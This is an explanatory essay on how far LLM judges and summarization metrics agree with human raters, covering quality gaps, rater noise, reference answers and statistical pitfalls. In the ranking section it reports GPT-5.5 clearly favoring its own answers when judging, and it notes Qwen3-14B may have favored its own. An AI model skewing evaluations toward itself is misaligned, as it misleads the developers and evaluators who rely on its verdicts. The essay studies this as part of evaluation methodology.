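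Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the experiment on Peyrard's summaries and on a newer set based on nearly 11,000 news articles. They divided the range of scores into three equal parts. Agreement fell as they went from the full range to the top two thirds and then to the top third, just as Peyrard had found. But it was also low within both the bottom third and the middle third. The table gives some of their τ values for the 2008–2009 topics. BERTScore and MoverScore are newer metrics that use a language model to compare meanings.

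| Metrics compared | Full range | Bottom third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore and ROUGE-2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| MoverScore and ROUGE-1 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| ROUGE-2 and JS-2 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

On these topics, all fifteen pairs of metrics agreed more in the top third than in the bottom third, which is the opposite of what Peyrard's explanation requires. On the news articles, seven pairs agreed more at the top and eight agreed less. The comparison between thirds is inexact because Bhandari and colleagues averaged only the statistically significant correlations, which raises the averages most where there are few summaries. But there is no evidence in the data that agreement falls sharply only at the top.

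Peyrard reported a second trend. He picked a summary at random, counted the summaries that beat it on at least one metric, and calculated what share of these beat it on every metric. This share fell as the starting summary got better. Bhandari and colleagues found the same decline after replacing all the scores with random numbers. Few summaries can beat a high-scoring one on every metric, while many can still beat it on one, so the share would fall even if the metrics behaved identically at every level.

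The reply is convincing on the main point, but it doesn't explain everything. Each of Bhandari and colleagues' thirds was about as wide as the range of the old human-rated summaries, on which the metrics had agreed well. End-to-end width may be the wrong measure, since range restriction depends on the standard deviation and summaries can bunch together within a wide band. The old summaries also came from real systems rather than an algorithm optimizing for high scores.

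Peyrard's way of choosing the top group may also have produced some of the negative correlations. He kept summaries that beat the baseline on at least one metric, so a summary with a low score on one metric could get in only through a high score on another. This can make unrelated metrics look negatively correlated. For example, if an evaluator keeps every item in the top 16% on either of two unrelated metrics, the two sets of scores for the kept items will correlate at about −0.57.

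Bhandari and colleagues sorted the summaries into bands by their average score across the metrics, which created a milder form of the same problem. Among summaries with similar averages, a high score on one metric tends to go with low scores on the others. Some of the disagreement in both studies therefore comes from using the metrics under test to choose the summaries.

### What happened when people rated the newer summaries

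Metrics can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) collected the human judgments that Peyrard had called for. Crowdworkers read summaries of 100 news articles from 25 recent systems and checked which facts from a reference summary each one contained. The paper then compared the metrics with these judgments for all the systems and for smaller and smaller groups of the best ones.

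With all 25 systems pooled, the correlations fell as the group shrank, and some became negative. But among the 11 extractive systems, which copied sentences from the article, four metrics matched human judgments better as the group shrank: Sentence Mover Similarity and the three common versions of ROUGE. Among the 14 systems that wrote new sentences, ROUGE-2 matched human judgments well in groups of every size.

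Bhandari and colleagues did not test these trends for significance because they had so few systems, so the exceptions and some of the declines could be due to chance. But a correlation can also rise in a narrower group if the metric badly overrates one weak system, because removing that system can raise the correlation more than the narrower range lowers it. In translation, for example, most metrics scored one poor Gujarati–English system too high, and BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 when Mathur and colleagues left that system out.

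Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) studied the gap between systems directly in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. Researchers usually test a metric on every pair of systems, including many with an obvious winner, but they use it to compare a new system with a slightly older one. Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent papers and found an average reported improvement of half a point of ROUGE-1, so they recalculated the correlations using only pairs of systems with similar scores.

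On one dataset of 16 systems, τ between BERTScore and human judgments fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the closest fifth. If there are no ties, BERTScore ranked about 88% of all pairs the way people did, but only 71% of the close ones. For ROUGE-1, τ fell from 0.45 to 0.08 on pairs less than half a point apart, or from about 72% agreement to 54%. On a second dataset, τ for ROUGE-1 fell from 0.73 to zero. ROUGE-1's agreement with people was therefore close to chance when systems differed by as much as a typical published improvement.

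These figures are imprecise because a fifth of the pairs among 16 systems is only 24 pairs. Mathur and colleagues found something similar in translation with 1,362 pairs of systems. Most papers reported improvements of one or two BLEU points, and differences of this size matched a real improvement in human ratings only about half the time.

Easy pairs therefore account for much of a metric's apparent success, just as unequal models raised GPT-4's average on MT-Bench. Deutsch and colleagues did not separate pairs by quality level, so their study shows that small gaps lower agreement but not whether high quality lowers it further.

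### Evidence from LLM judges

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) offers a comparison with LLM judges, although its purpose was different. It studied "vibe-testing", in which people try out models informally on their own tasks. Of the 51 people surveyed, 82% had done this. The researchers automated the practice by having a language model rewrite programming problems to suit four imaginary users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. LLM judges then compared two models' answers from each user's point of view. The judges agreed with each other more on some pairs of models than on others.

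| Models compared | Agreement between judges | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o | 85% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B | 82% | 0.38 |
| Gemini-3 Pro and Gemma-3 4B | 82% | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B | 64% | 0.30 |

The judges agreed least often when comparing the two Qwen3 models, which belong to the same generation of one family and differ mainly in size. Neither model won consistently, with the larger one winning between 38% and 67% of comparisons, depending on the user and the type of prompt. GPT-5.1 is stronger than either, yet the judges agreed more often on pairs that included it. This pattern fits an effect of the narrower gap between the models and is hard to explain by their quality level.

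The evidence is weaker than the 64% suggests, though. The kappa values (Fleiss's version, for more than two judges) differ less than the raw percentages, probably because chance agreement is high when one model nearly always wins. GPT-5.1's win rate ranged from 1% to 97% across conditions. The judges also differed between pairs. Itzhak and colleagues left GPT-5.1 out of the Qwen comparison to save money, so the judges were GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B, and Qwen3-14B was judging its own answers. If it favored them, that alone could have lowered agreement.

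The Gemini comparison shows why win rates are a poor measure of the gap. On the unpersonalized problems, Gemini-3 Pro beat the much smaller Gemma-3 4B only about half the time for three of the four users. As with the MT-Bench model pairs, an even split doesn't show that individual answers were close.

### Whether the models being compared are getting closer

Models can improve without the quality gaps between them shrinking. The gap between the leading models narrows when the followers catch up and widens when one developer releases something much better. An evaluator who attributes a fall in agreement to a narrower gap should therefore check that the models in the test are closer in quality than those in the earlier one.

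Leaderboards based on human votes, such as Chatbot Arena, give a rough idea. They usually place models on the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, on which a lead of *d* points implies an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 20-point lead wins about 53%. The point scale has no fixed zero, so it makes no sense to describe one model as a certain percentage better than another.

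Developers would face many close comparisons even if the gaps between the best models were growing, because they mostly compare a new version with the previous one or with the strongest available rival. The half-point ROUGE improvements and the one- or two-point BLEU improvements came from this kind of comparison. The pairs a developer tests can therefore get closer in quality over time while the gaps across the industry stay the same.

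### Sorting pairs by gap and level

An evaluator with enough data can separate the two explanations by grouping pairs of answers by both quality gap and quality level. In the invented example below, a judge agrees with people on 84% of 1,000 pairs from older models, most of which have a clear winner. The other two columns show possible results for 1,000 pairs from newer models, most of which are close.

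| | Older models | Newer models, if only the gaps changed | Newer models, if the level also matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 60% (200 pairs) | 60% (800 pairs) | 52% (800 pairs) |
| Large gap | 90% (800 pairs) | 90% (200 pairs) | 80% (200 pairs) |
| All pairs | 84% | 66% | 58% |

In the middle column, overall agreement falls by 18 points because the mix of pairs has changed, while agreement on each kind of pair stays the same. In the last column, agreement is also lower within each row, so the narrower gaps cannot fully explain the drop.

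The evaluator can also estimate how much each change contributed. If the newer models had kept the old mix of 20% close pairs and 80% unequal ones, agreement in the last column would be 0.2 × 52 + 0.8 × 80 = 74%. The higher quality level therefore accounts for about 10 of the 26 points lost, and the narrower gaps account for the rest.

The number of pairs in each cell limits what an evaluator can conclude. In the last column, the ten-point difference between unequal pairs is more than three standard errors, while the eight-point difference between close pairs is only about two. A small test set may show that agreement depends on the gap without showing whether it also depends on the level.

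Broad categories can also mislead. If pairs in the "small gap" category differ by an average of 0.8 points for the older models and 0.3 for the newer ones, the gap could still explain a difference between the columns. Bands of equal width help, as Bhandari and colleagues recommended for metrics, but matching individual pairs with nearly the same gap is better. Some cells may be impossible to fill. For example, two answers that average 9.5 on a ten-point scale cannot be more than one point apart. If few pairs at the top are naturally unequal, the evaluator can make some by inserting errors into one of two strong answers.

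A low figure in the high-level column may arise because the judge cannot check difficult content, or because people find strong answers harder to rate consistently. The table does not show which cause is responsible, only that the gap in quality does not explain all of the disagreement.

The gap and the quality level must be measured independently of the judge under test. Suppose that the true gaps in a set of pairs have a standard deviation of 1, as does the judge's noise, and an evaluator selects the pairs that the judge scored as almost equal. Many of these pairs are not close. Their true gaps average 0.56 in size, and the judge scored them as nearly equal because its errors happened to cancel the difference. The judge will be right on only about half of the selected pairs, which could be mistaken for complete failure on close pairs. If an independent source had chosen pairs with the same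 true gaps, the judge would have been right on 70% of them.

Deutsch and colleagues defined closeness by the score of the metric they were testing, so their figures have this problem if read as a measure of how performance depends on the true gap. The figures do correctly show how far to trust a metric when the difference in its scores is small.

An evaluator can use people's ratings to estimate both the gap and the level, but should not use the same ratings to sort the pairs and to test the judge. Otherwise, a pair on which people happened to split will land in the small-gap row and automatically lower the agreement there. With six ratings per pair, the evaluator could use three for sorting and three for testing. Where ratings are scarce, the evaluator can sometimes build the gap into the answers, as Usami and colleagues did by varying the number of requirements each answer met. Pairs could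 then differ by one requirement at both a low and a high level, for example two against three and eight against nine.

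## Using human–human agreement as the reference

An LLM judge that agrees with people on 65% of pairs could be poor or nearly perfect, depending on how often people agree with each other. If two people agree on 90% of the same pairs, the judge is missing differences that people can see. If they agree on only 58%, even a perfect judge might agree with each of them on only about 70% of pairs, because their verdicts are noisy.

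Human–human agreement has to be measured on the same pairs as the judge's agreement with humans, because people also agree less with each other when two outputs are close in quality. An evaluator who compares a judge's 65% agreement on close pairs with the 81% that MT-Bench's human labelers reached in 2023 would blame the judge for a difference between the test sets.

### Collecting overlapping labels

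Many test sets have one human label per pair. This is enough to calculate how often the judge and people agree, but not to tell who is wrong when they disagree. That requires at least two people to label the same pairs. A third person makes it possible to take a majority vote, or to compare the judge with one person by how well each matches the other two.

Collecting more labels per pair means labeling fewer pairs for the same money. The table shows the trade-off for a budget of 300 labels, assuming that all pairs are equally hard, each person picks the better answer 70% of the time, and the judge does so 80% of the time.

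| Design | Standard error of human–human agreement | Standard error of judge–human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 150 pairs, 2 labels each | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 100 pairs, 3 labels each | 3.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 60 pairs, 5 labels each | 2.7 points | 3.4 points |

Three labels per pair is a reasonable compromise here. Real pairs vary in difficulty, which is a reason to cover more of them.

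The human raters should have the same instructions as the automated judge and the same option to call a tie. They should not see each other's labels or the judge's verdict before giving their own. It also helps to vary which raters label the same pairs of outputs, since two colleagues who always label together may agree because they trained together.

Even in a large study, two raters rarely judge the same comparison by chance. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare answers from four AI systems to medical questions in their own specialties. The physicians gave 1,156 ratings on 620 questions, but two ratings could be compared only if they covered the same question, the same two systems and the same display format. There were six possible pairs of systems and two formats, and the published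 averages suggest that only about a hundred pairs of ratings met all three conditions.

Agreement rates also depend on how agreement is defined. The physicians used a five-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and Feng and colleagues counted two ratings as agreeing if they were at most one step apart. The physicians agreed 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the criterion. Two people choosing among the five options at random would agree 52% of the time. Chance agreement would rise to 66% if both chose "about equal" for 40% of pairs, "somewhat better" for 20% on each side and "much better" for 10% on each side. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, ranged from 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the criteria and was only 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify. Comparing an LLM judge's exact-match rate with the physicians' 74% to 77% would make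 the judge look much worse than it was.

### Pairs with more than one defensible verdict

People disagree partly because they make mistakes and partly because they want different things from an answer. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recorded AI safety researchers discussing research proposals that they had scored differently, and used a language model to sort the reasons. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. More careful reading or better writing would settle most of these. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% from different views of how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty.

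Luke Guerdan and colleagues call the second kind of problem rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). A rating is indeterminate when the instructions allow more than one correct verdict. For example, a short answer may be better for an expert and a long one for a beginner, so if the instructions don't mention the reader, a careful person could defend either choice. A tie option only partly solves this, because "equally good" is a different judgment from "better for some purposes and worse for others", and people who hold the second view may still pick a winner.

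If people have to choose when either verdict is defensible, they will fall back on some habit, and a judge with the same habit will appear more accurate. Suppose 60 of 100 pairs have one right verdict, on which people always agree. On the other 40, either verdict is defensible, but people pick the longer answer 80% of the time. Judge X gets 95% of the clear pairs right and picks the longer answer half the time on the rest. Judge Y gets 85% of the clear pairs right but always picks the longer answer on the rest.

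| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with forced choices | 77% | 83% |
| Verdicts that people would accept | 97% | 91% |

An evaluator who relied on forced choices would select Y, which makes three times as many real mistakes. The evaluator could instead let people mark every verdict they would accept and count the judge as right if it gives any of them. This takes more effort. The result also means little if people accept everything, so the evaluator should report how many pairs had only one acceptable verdict.

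A less direct way to detect different standards is to check whether people agree with themselves more than with others. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 long questions based on cases from their own work, and two experts independently evaluated six models' responses to each. They scored every response on five general qualities, checked it against a list of requirements for that question, and ranked all six by preference. The τ between an expert's ranking and the order implied by the same expert's scores was 0.77, but between two experts' rankings it was only 0.34. If there were no ties, an expert's ranking and scores would put a pair of responses in the same order about 88% of the time, and two experts' rankings would do so about 67% of the time.

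So the experts mostly had a definite view of each response, but their views differed. This doesn't prove that both views were defensible, because an expert who misread a response would have carried the error into both the scores and the ranking. Agreement was somewhat higher on the checklists, with a τ of 0.43, probably because the list of requirements left less to personal judgment.

### The alternative annotator test

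Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed the alternative annotator test in 2025 to decide whether a language model can replace a human annotator. The test requires at least three people to label the same items. The evaluator leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model or that person agrees more with the others.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have each labeled 100 pairs, and the evaluator leaves out Ann. For each pair, the evaluator counts how many of the other two the judge agrees with and how many Ann agrees with. Whoever has the higher count wins the pair, and both get credit if the counts are equal. The judge's win rate, $\rho_J$, must then be significantly higher than Ann's win rate, $\rho_H$, minus an allowance ε:

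$$\rho_J > \rho_H - \varepsilon$$

The allowance lets an evaluator accept a slightly worse match because a judge is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest a larger allowance when the people are expensive experts than when they are crowdworkers. The evaluator repeats the comparison leaving out Ben and then Cara, and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

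The choice of ε can decide the outcome. Suppose the judge does better than Ann on 12 pairs, Ann does better on 20, and they tie on 68. Then $\rho_J$ is 0.80 and $\rho_H$ is 0.88, so the judge is 8 points behind, with a standard error of about 5.6. If ε is 0.20, the judge beats the limit by 12 points, about two standard errors, and passes against Ann. If ε is 0.15, the margin is only 7 points, which could be luck, so the judge fails.

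The test is better than comparing two agreement rates by eye, because it compares the model and the person against the same people on the same pairs. But passing only shows that the judge agrees with people about as well as another person would. If the people are all guessing, a coin flip would agree with them just as well, and it would easily pass on 100 pairs with an allowance of 0.20. Reports of the result should therefore include the human–human agreement rate, since a pass means little when that rate is near chance.

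The test also requires the same people to label at least a few dozen pairs, and few studies are set up this way. *EuroExec* had only two experts per response, so leaving one out would not leave a group to compare the judge and that expert against. Most of the clinical comparisons had only one physician.

### A judge that agrees with people more than they agree with each other

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, built a system that proposes unusual research directions by combining ideas from published papers. An automated pipeline turned its ideas and those of competing methods into research reports, and GPT-5.5 judged which reports were better. To check the judge, the researchers recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise, and assigned five to each of ten pairs of reports. The judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while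 two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. The judge also agreed with the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

Artiles and colleagues conclude that the judge follows expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does. Their results are consistent with this, because if the experts differ only through independent errors, a perfect judge could reach only about 70%, and theirs reached 68%.

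However, the figures are also consistent with a much weaker judge. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%. A judge flipping a coin would side with the majority on at least eight of ten pairs about 5% of the time. The experts may also have agreed no more often than they would by chance. If all 50 had guessed, their expected agreement rate would have been 50%, with a standard error of 5 points, so 58% is less than two standard errors above guessing.

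More experts per pair would not have helped much, because the main limitation is the number of pairs. Ten pairs are too few to show whether the judge does well on close reports and badly on unequal ones, or the reverse. And since each expert saw only one pair, the data can't show whether some experts consistently disagreed with the rest. The results justify trying the judge on a larger sample, but they only weakly support the researchers' later use of it in 224 comparisons.

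### How filtering changes the human figure

*TASTE* took the opposite approach and kept only the pairs on which a researcher had a strong preference. It tests whether models can tell good AI safety proposals from weaker ones, a skill they would need to take over part of the research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read the proposals for each question, first scoring them alone, then discussing their scores in pairs and revising them. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

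Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences only with those of the two people in the other discussion pair. This was a sensible precaution, because two people who have just persuaded each other will agree whether or not they are right.

| Agreement with researchers in the other pair | Weak confidence | Medium | Strong | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
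| After discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

Working alone, the researchers agreed barely more often than chance. The study's published summary emphasizes the rise from 53% to 68%, which combines the effects of discussion and of selecting confident judgments. Discussion alone didn't raise overall agreement. It may have helped with confident judgments, where agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but each figure is based on only about 70 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

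Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart. Among proposals for the same question, this raised agreement from 68% to 83% but left only 18 comparisons. They therefore added pairs of proposals written for different questions. One proposal appeared in 40 of the resulting 166 pairs, so they limited each proposal to at most ten pairs, which reduced the benchmark to 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

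Often no second researcher had read both proposals in a pair. To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues took each proposal's score from one of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, chosen at random. The label favored the proposal with the higher score in 77% of cases, excluding ties. When they required the same person to have scored both proposals, the figure was 83%, but only 50 of the 92 proposal pairs qualified.

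The 77% is how often researchers' scores agreed with another researcher's label, and a better judge could exceed it. If the scores and labels were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would be right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would agree with the labels about 87% of the time. The 77% also covers only pairs on which one researcher was confident and saw a large difference. It is weak evidence of how well researchers can choose between two proposals of similar quality, and the 53% in the table suggests that they would find it hard.

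The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. With 92 pairs, the standard error for a model that guesses is 5.2 points, or somewhat more because the same proposals recur. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would reach 60% about four times in ten. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. This is slight further evidence that it has some skill, though these tests all used the same pairs.

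The gap between 60% and 77% is more convincing than the gap between 60% and chance, but the comparison is slightly uneven. The researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague before giving the scores behind the 77%, while the models had no discussion step.

Some of the models' errors came from applying a different standard. The researchers and the models were given the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, but the models often judged by this anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs from the same question. Noise pulls a judge's score toward 50%, so a score that far below 50% suggests a consistent preference for something the researchers didn't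 value. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models did 17 points better on the same-question pairs.

Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance on *TASTE*. The benchmark left out the pairs that the researchers themselves found close, so small quality gaps are not a good explanation for the low scores.

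### Individual verdicts and rankings of models

Evaluators often care more about which model is better overall than about single verdicts. People who disagree about many individual answers can still produce a reliable ranking, because their errors average out. In *EuroExec*, two experts ordered a pair of responses the same way only about two thirds of the time, but the average scores separated every model from the next in the ranking, with p-values of about one in a million or less. Arnal and colleagues calculated that 100 questions would usually have been enough to separate adjacent models at the 1% level.

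An LLM judge's ranking can still be wrong, because averaging doesn't remove a consistent preference. In the clinical study, Feng and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the same comparisons as the physicians, then ranked the four systems by each judge's verdicts. For each judge, they averaged the τ between its rankings and the physicians' over the five criteria. There are six pairs of systems and five criteria, so if no systems tied, each average can be converted into a count out of 30.

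| Judge | Average τ with physicians | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |

The judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence, a specialized medical tool, was the best system, but disagreed about the other three. GPT-5.5 clearly favored its own answers, which the physicians had ranked last on every criterion. With only four systems, even a judge that otherwise copied the physicians' ranking would have a τ of zero if it moved the last system to first place.

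The negative correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random ranking of four systems has a negative τ three times in eight, and the five criteria are too closely related to count as five independent tests. The physicians were also nearly evenly split on some of the ranking. On accuracy, they preferred Gemini to Claude in 28.5% of direct comparisons and Claude to Gemini in 26.4%, and rated the rest about equal. Putting these two in the opposite order would still lower a judge's τ by 0.33. The study does show that GPT-5.5 was a poor judge of itself, and that a judge can agree with experts about the winner but not about the rest. Feng and colleagues did not report how often the judges matched physicians on individual comparisons, but they released the ratings, so others could calculate it.

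A judge can also rank models correctly but misjudge the size of the differences between them. Experts in *EuroExec* gave the six models average scores between 3.04 and 4.14 out of 5. Suppose an LLM judge gave each model a score twice as far from the overall average, from 2.43 to 4.63. Its scores would correlate perfectly with the experts' and produce the same ranking. But the gap between the best and worst models would be 2.2 points instead of 1.1, and a developer who relied on the judge would think every improvement was twice as large as experts would say. An evaluator can detect this by plotting the judge's scores against the human ones and checking the slope as well as the correlation.

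The clinical study found this kind of exaggeration. All three models tended to report larger differences between win and loss rates than the physicians did, which Feng and colleagues describe as overconfidence. Two other things could explain at least part of this. The prompt told the models to use the whole scale and to call a tie only when answers were truly indistinguishable, which would make their verdicts more extreme. Noise in human ratings also makes differences look smaller. If the quality gap is half as large as a physician's noise, the physician will prefer the better answer 69% of the time, a lead of 38 points. A judge with half as much noise will prefer it 84% of the time, a lead of 68 points, without being overconfident. The physicians' ratings were probably quite noisy, since they took a median of about two minutes to rate two answers on all five criteria.

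### Agreement among LLM judges

Human labels are expensive, but agreement among several LLM judges may be a poor substitute for them. In the clinical study, the three judges combined matched the physicians' order on 14 of 30 pairs of systems, fewer than either Gemini or Claude did alone. In *LLMAdBench*, voting among the eight judges brought almost no improvement.

Voting corrects errors only if the judges make different ones. Suppose the same feature misleads three judges into the wrong choice on 30% of pairs, and on the rest each is right 85% of the time, independently of the others. Any two judges agree on 82% of pairs, but each is right on only 60%, and a majority vote is right on 66%. A person who is right 80% of the time and isn't misled by the feature would agree with any one of these judges on 56% of pairs, but an evaluator without human labels would see only the judges' 82% agreement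 with each other.

The *TASTE* results suggest that models from different developers can share errors like this, since they commonly gave too much weight to the original question. Adding more models of the same kind to a panel would make such a preference look like a consensus.

Agreement between judges is still useful for finding pairs that deserve a closer look. When the judges disagree, either at least one of them is wrong or the pair has more than one defensible verdict. But an evaluator who sends only those pairs to people will miss the errors that all the judges share, so people should also label a random sample of the pairs on which the judges are unanimous.

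## Checking whether the judge can assess the content

LLM judges can all be wrong about a pair because none of them can check the answers. One MT-Bench question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but the benchmark's reference answer, which GPT-4 wrote, gives 0 because of a sign error. If one model answers 3 and another answers 0, the quality gap is large, and anyone who can calculate the area will see it. A judge that makes the same sign error will probably pick the wrong answer.

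When a judge doesn't understand the content, agreement falls, just as it does when two answers are nearly equal. A stronger judge or an answer key can help with the first problem, but neither will make nearly equal answers easier to separate.

### Noise and surface cues

In the discrimination model, a judge that can't follow the content has a larger σ. Suppose one answer is right, the other is wrong, and the gap between them is 2. A person with σ = 1 picks the right answer 98% of the time. A judge that can't follow the content might have σ = 4 and pick the right answer 69% of the time. The person and the judge would then agree on 68% of these pairs. Two competent judges with σ = 1 would also agree 68% of the time if the gap were about 0.84, so an evaluator can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether the judge can't follow the content or the answers are close in quality.

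The judge may also fall back on things it can assess, such as fluency, a confident tone or a tidy layout. If the wrong answer is more polished, and the judge's bias toward polish is worth 4 on the same scale, the judge will pick the right answer only 31% of the time.

### Judging questions the judge got wrong

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether judges do worse on questions they can't answer themselves. They used 160 new questions on business and finance and the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, for which they corrected 15 faulty reference answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases in which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

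They then paired correct responses with incorrect ones to the same question, so every pair had a right choice. Five models judged the pairs with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. The table shows kappa between each judge and the analysts, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly.

| Judge | Judge was right: no reference | Own answer | Human reference | Judge was wrong: no reference | Own answer | Human reference |
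|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

If the correct response came first in half of the pairs, GPT-4o's kappa of 0.78 corresponds to about 89% accuracy and its 0.30 to about 65%. Phi-4 did no better than guessing on the questions it had got wrong. An overall figure can hide how poorly a judge does on questions it answered incorrectly. GPT-4o answered about 70% of the questions correctly, so its average mostly reflects its performance on those.

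On the questions GPT-4o got wrong, a human-written reference raised its kappa from 0.30 to 0.83, with the responses and labels unchanged. Most of the shortfall must therefore have come from what GPT-4o didn't know, although such questions are usually hard and might also have subtler wrong answers or less reliable human labels. The gain may be slightly inflated, because the analysts had the same reference when they labeled the responses, and any mistake in it could have misled them and the judge in the same way.

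### What makes a reference useful

Giving judges their own answer as the reference helped all five when that answer was right. When it was wrong, it lowered kappa for four and left Phi-4's unchanged. Most of these drops are within the margin of error, but they suggest that telling a judge to solve the problem first is no substitute for an answer key. Zheng and colleagues used a similar prompt for mathematics in 2023. It told the judge to compare each answer with a reference and correct any mistakes, but GPT-4 had written the references, including the triangle solution.

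A reference can be useful even if a person didn't write it. When Krumdick and colleagues used GPT-4o answers that people had checked and found correct as references, judges did almost as well as with human-written ones. Checking an answer usually takes less work than writing one. Wrong references made judges reject correct responses, and a slightly wrong reference could do more harm than an unrelated one or none at all. A plausible solution with one bad step may look authoritative, whereas a judge can easily ignore irrelevant text.

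A good reference can also let a weaker model judge answers to questions it could not answer itself. Badshah and Sajjad (2024) found this for short factual questions in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, and the table above shows it for harder ones. With human-written references, Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 on the questions it had got wrong. When GPT-4o, a much stronger model, had to rely on its own answers, it reached only 0.16 on the questions it had got wrong. The two sets of questions differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

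Judges don't always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with different ones and told judges to grade by them. Even strong judges often failed to do so when the reference contradicted what they had learned in training. If the answer to a question has changed since then, a judge might reject the new answer despite having it in the prompt. But Krumdick and colleagues saw judges overrule references that were wrong and grade the response correctly. An evaluator can ask the judge to report any conflict with the reference and have a person check those cases.

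### Favoring the stronger model

*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) examines which wrong answers mislead judges. Open models solved problems from three mathematics datasets, and other models judged the solutions in pairs. For each pair, the judge decided whether both solutions, only the first, only the second, or neither was correct. When exactly one solution was correct, the best judge on each dataset gave the right verdict 69% to 80% of the time.

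The judges' accuracy varied widely around these averages, depending on which model wrote the correct solution. Some judges were almost always right when it came from the much stronger of the two models, but their accuracy was low, often below 20%, when it came from the weaker one. Stephan and colleagues concluded that judges favor stronger models' answers even when they are wrong, perhaps because those models write more convincingly.

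A score below 20% is less extreme here than it would be with two options, since guessing among four verdicts would give 25%. A judge that called both solutions correct would also be marked wrong, even though it hadn't preferred the stronger model. Problems that a strong model fails and a weak one solves are unusual, and the judge may have scored low on them because it made the same mistake as the strong model. In some cases the weak model may have reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Whatever its cause, the pattern is a serious problem for anyone who relies on single verdicts.

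To test whether style influenced the judges' verdicts, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the verdicts from word choice or from sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb. The classifiers could not check any mathematics, but they predicted 69% to 76% of the verdicts correctly. This fits the idea that judges use surface cues but doesn't prove it, because the wording of a solution may also reveal how hard the problem was, and some verdicts were probably more common than others.

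A preference for the stronger model can make a judge look competent. Suppose a judge knows no mathematics but always recognizes the stronger model's style and picks its answer. If the two models independently solve 80% and 50% of the problems, the judge will be right on 80% of the pairs with exactly one correct answer. If they solve 80% and 78%, it will be right on only 53% of those pairs. Each pair still has one right and one wrong answer, so agreement can fall as two models become more evenly matched even when the gaps between individual answers stay large.

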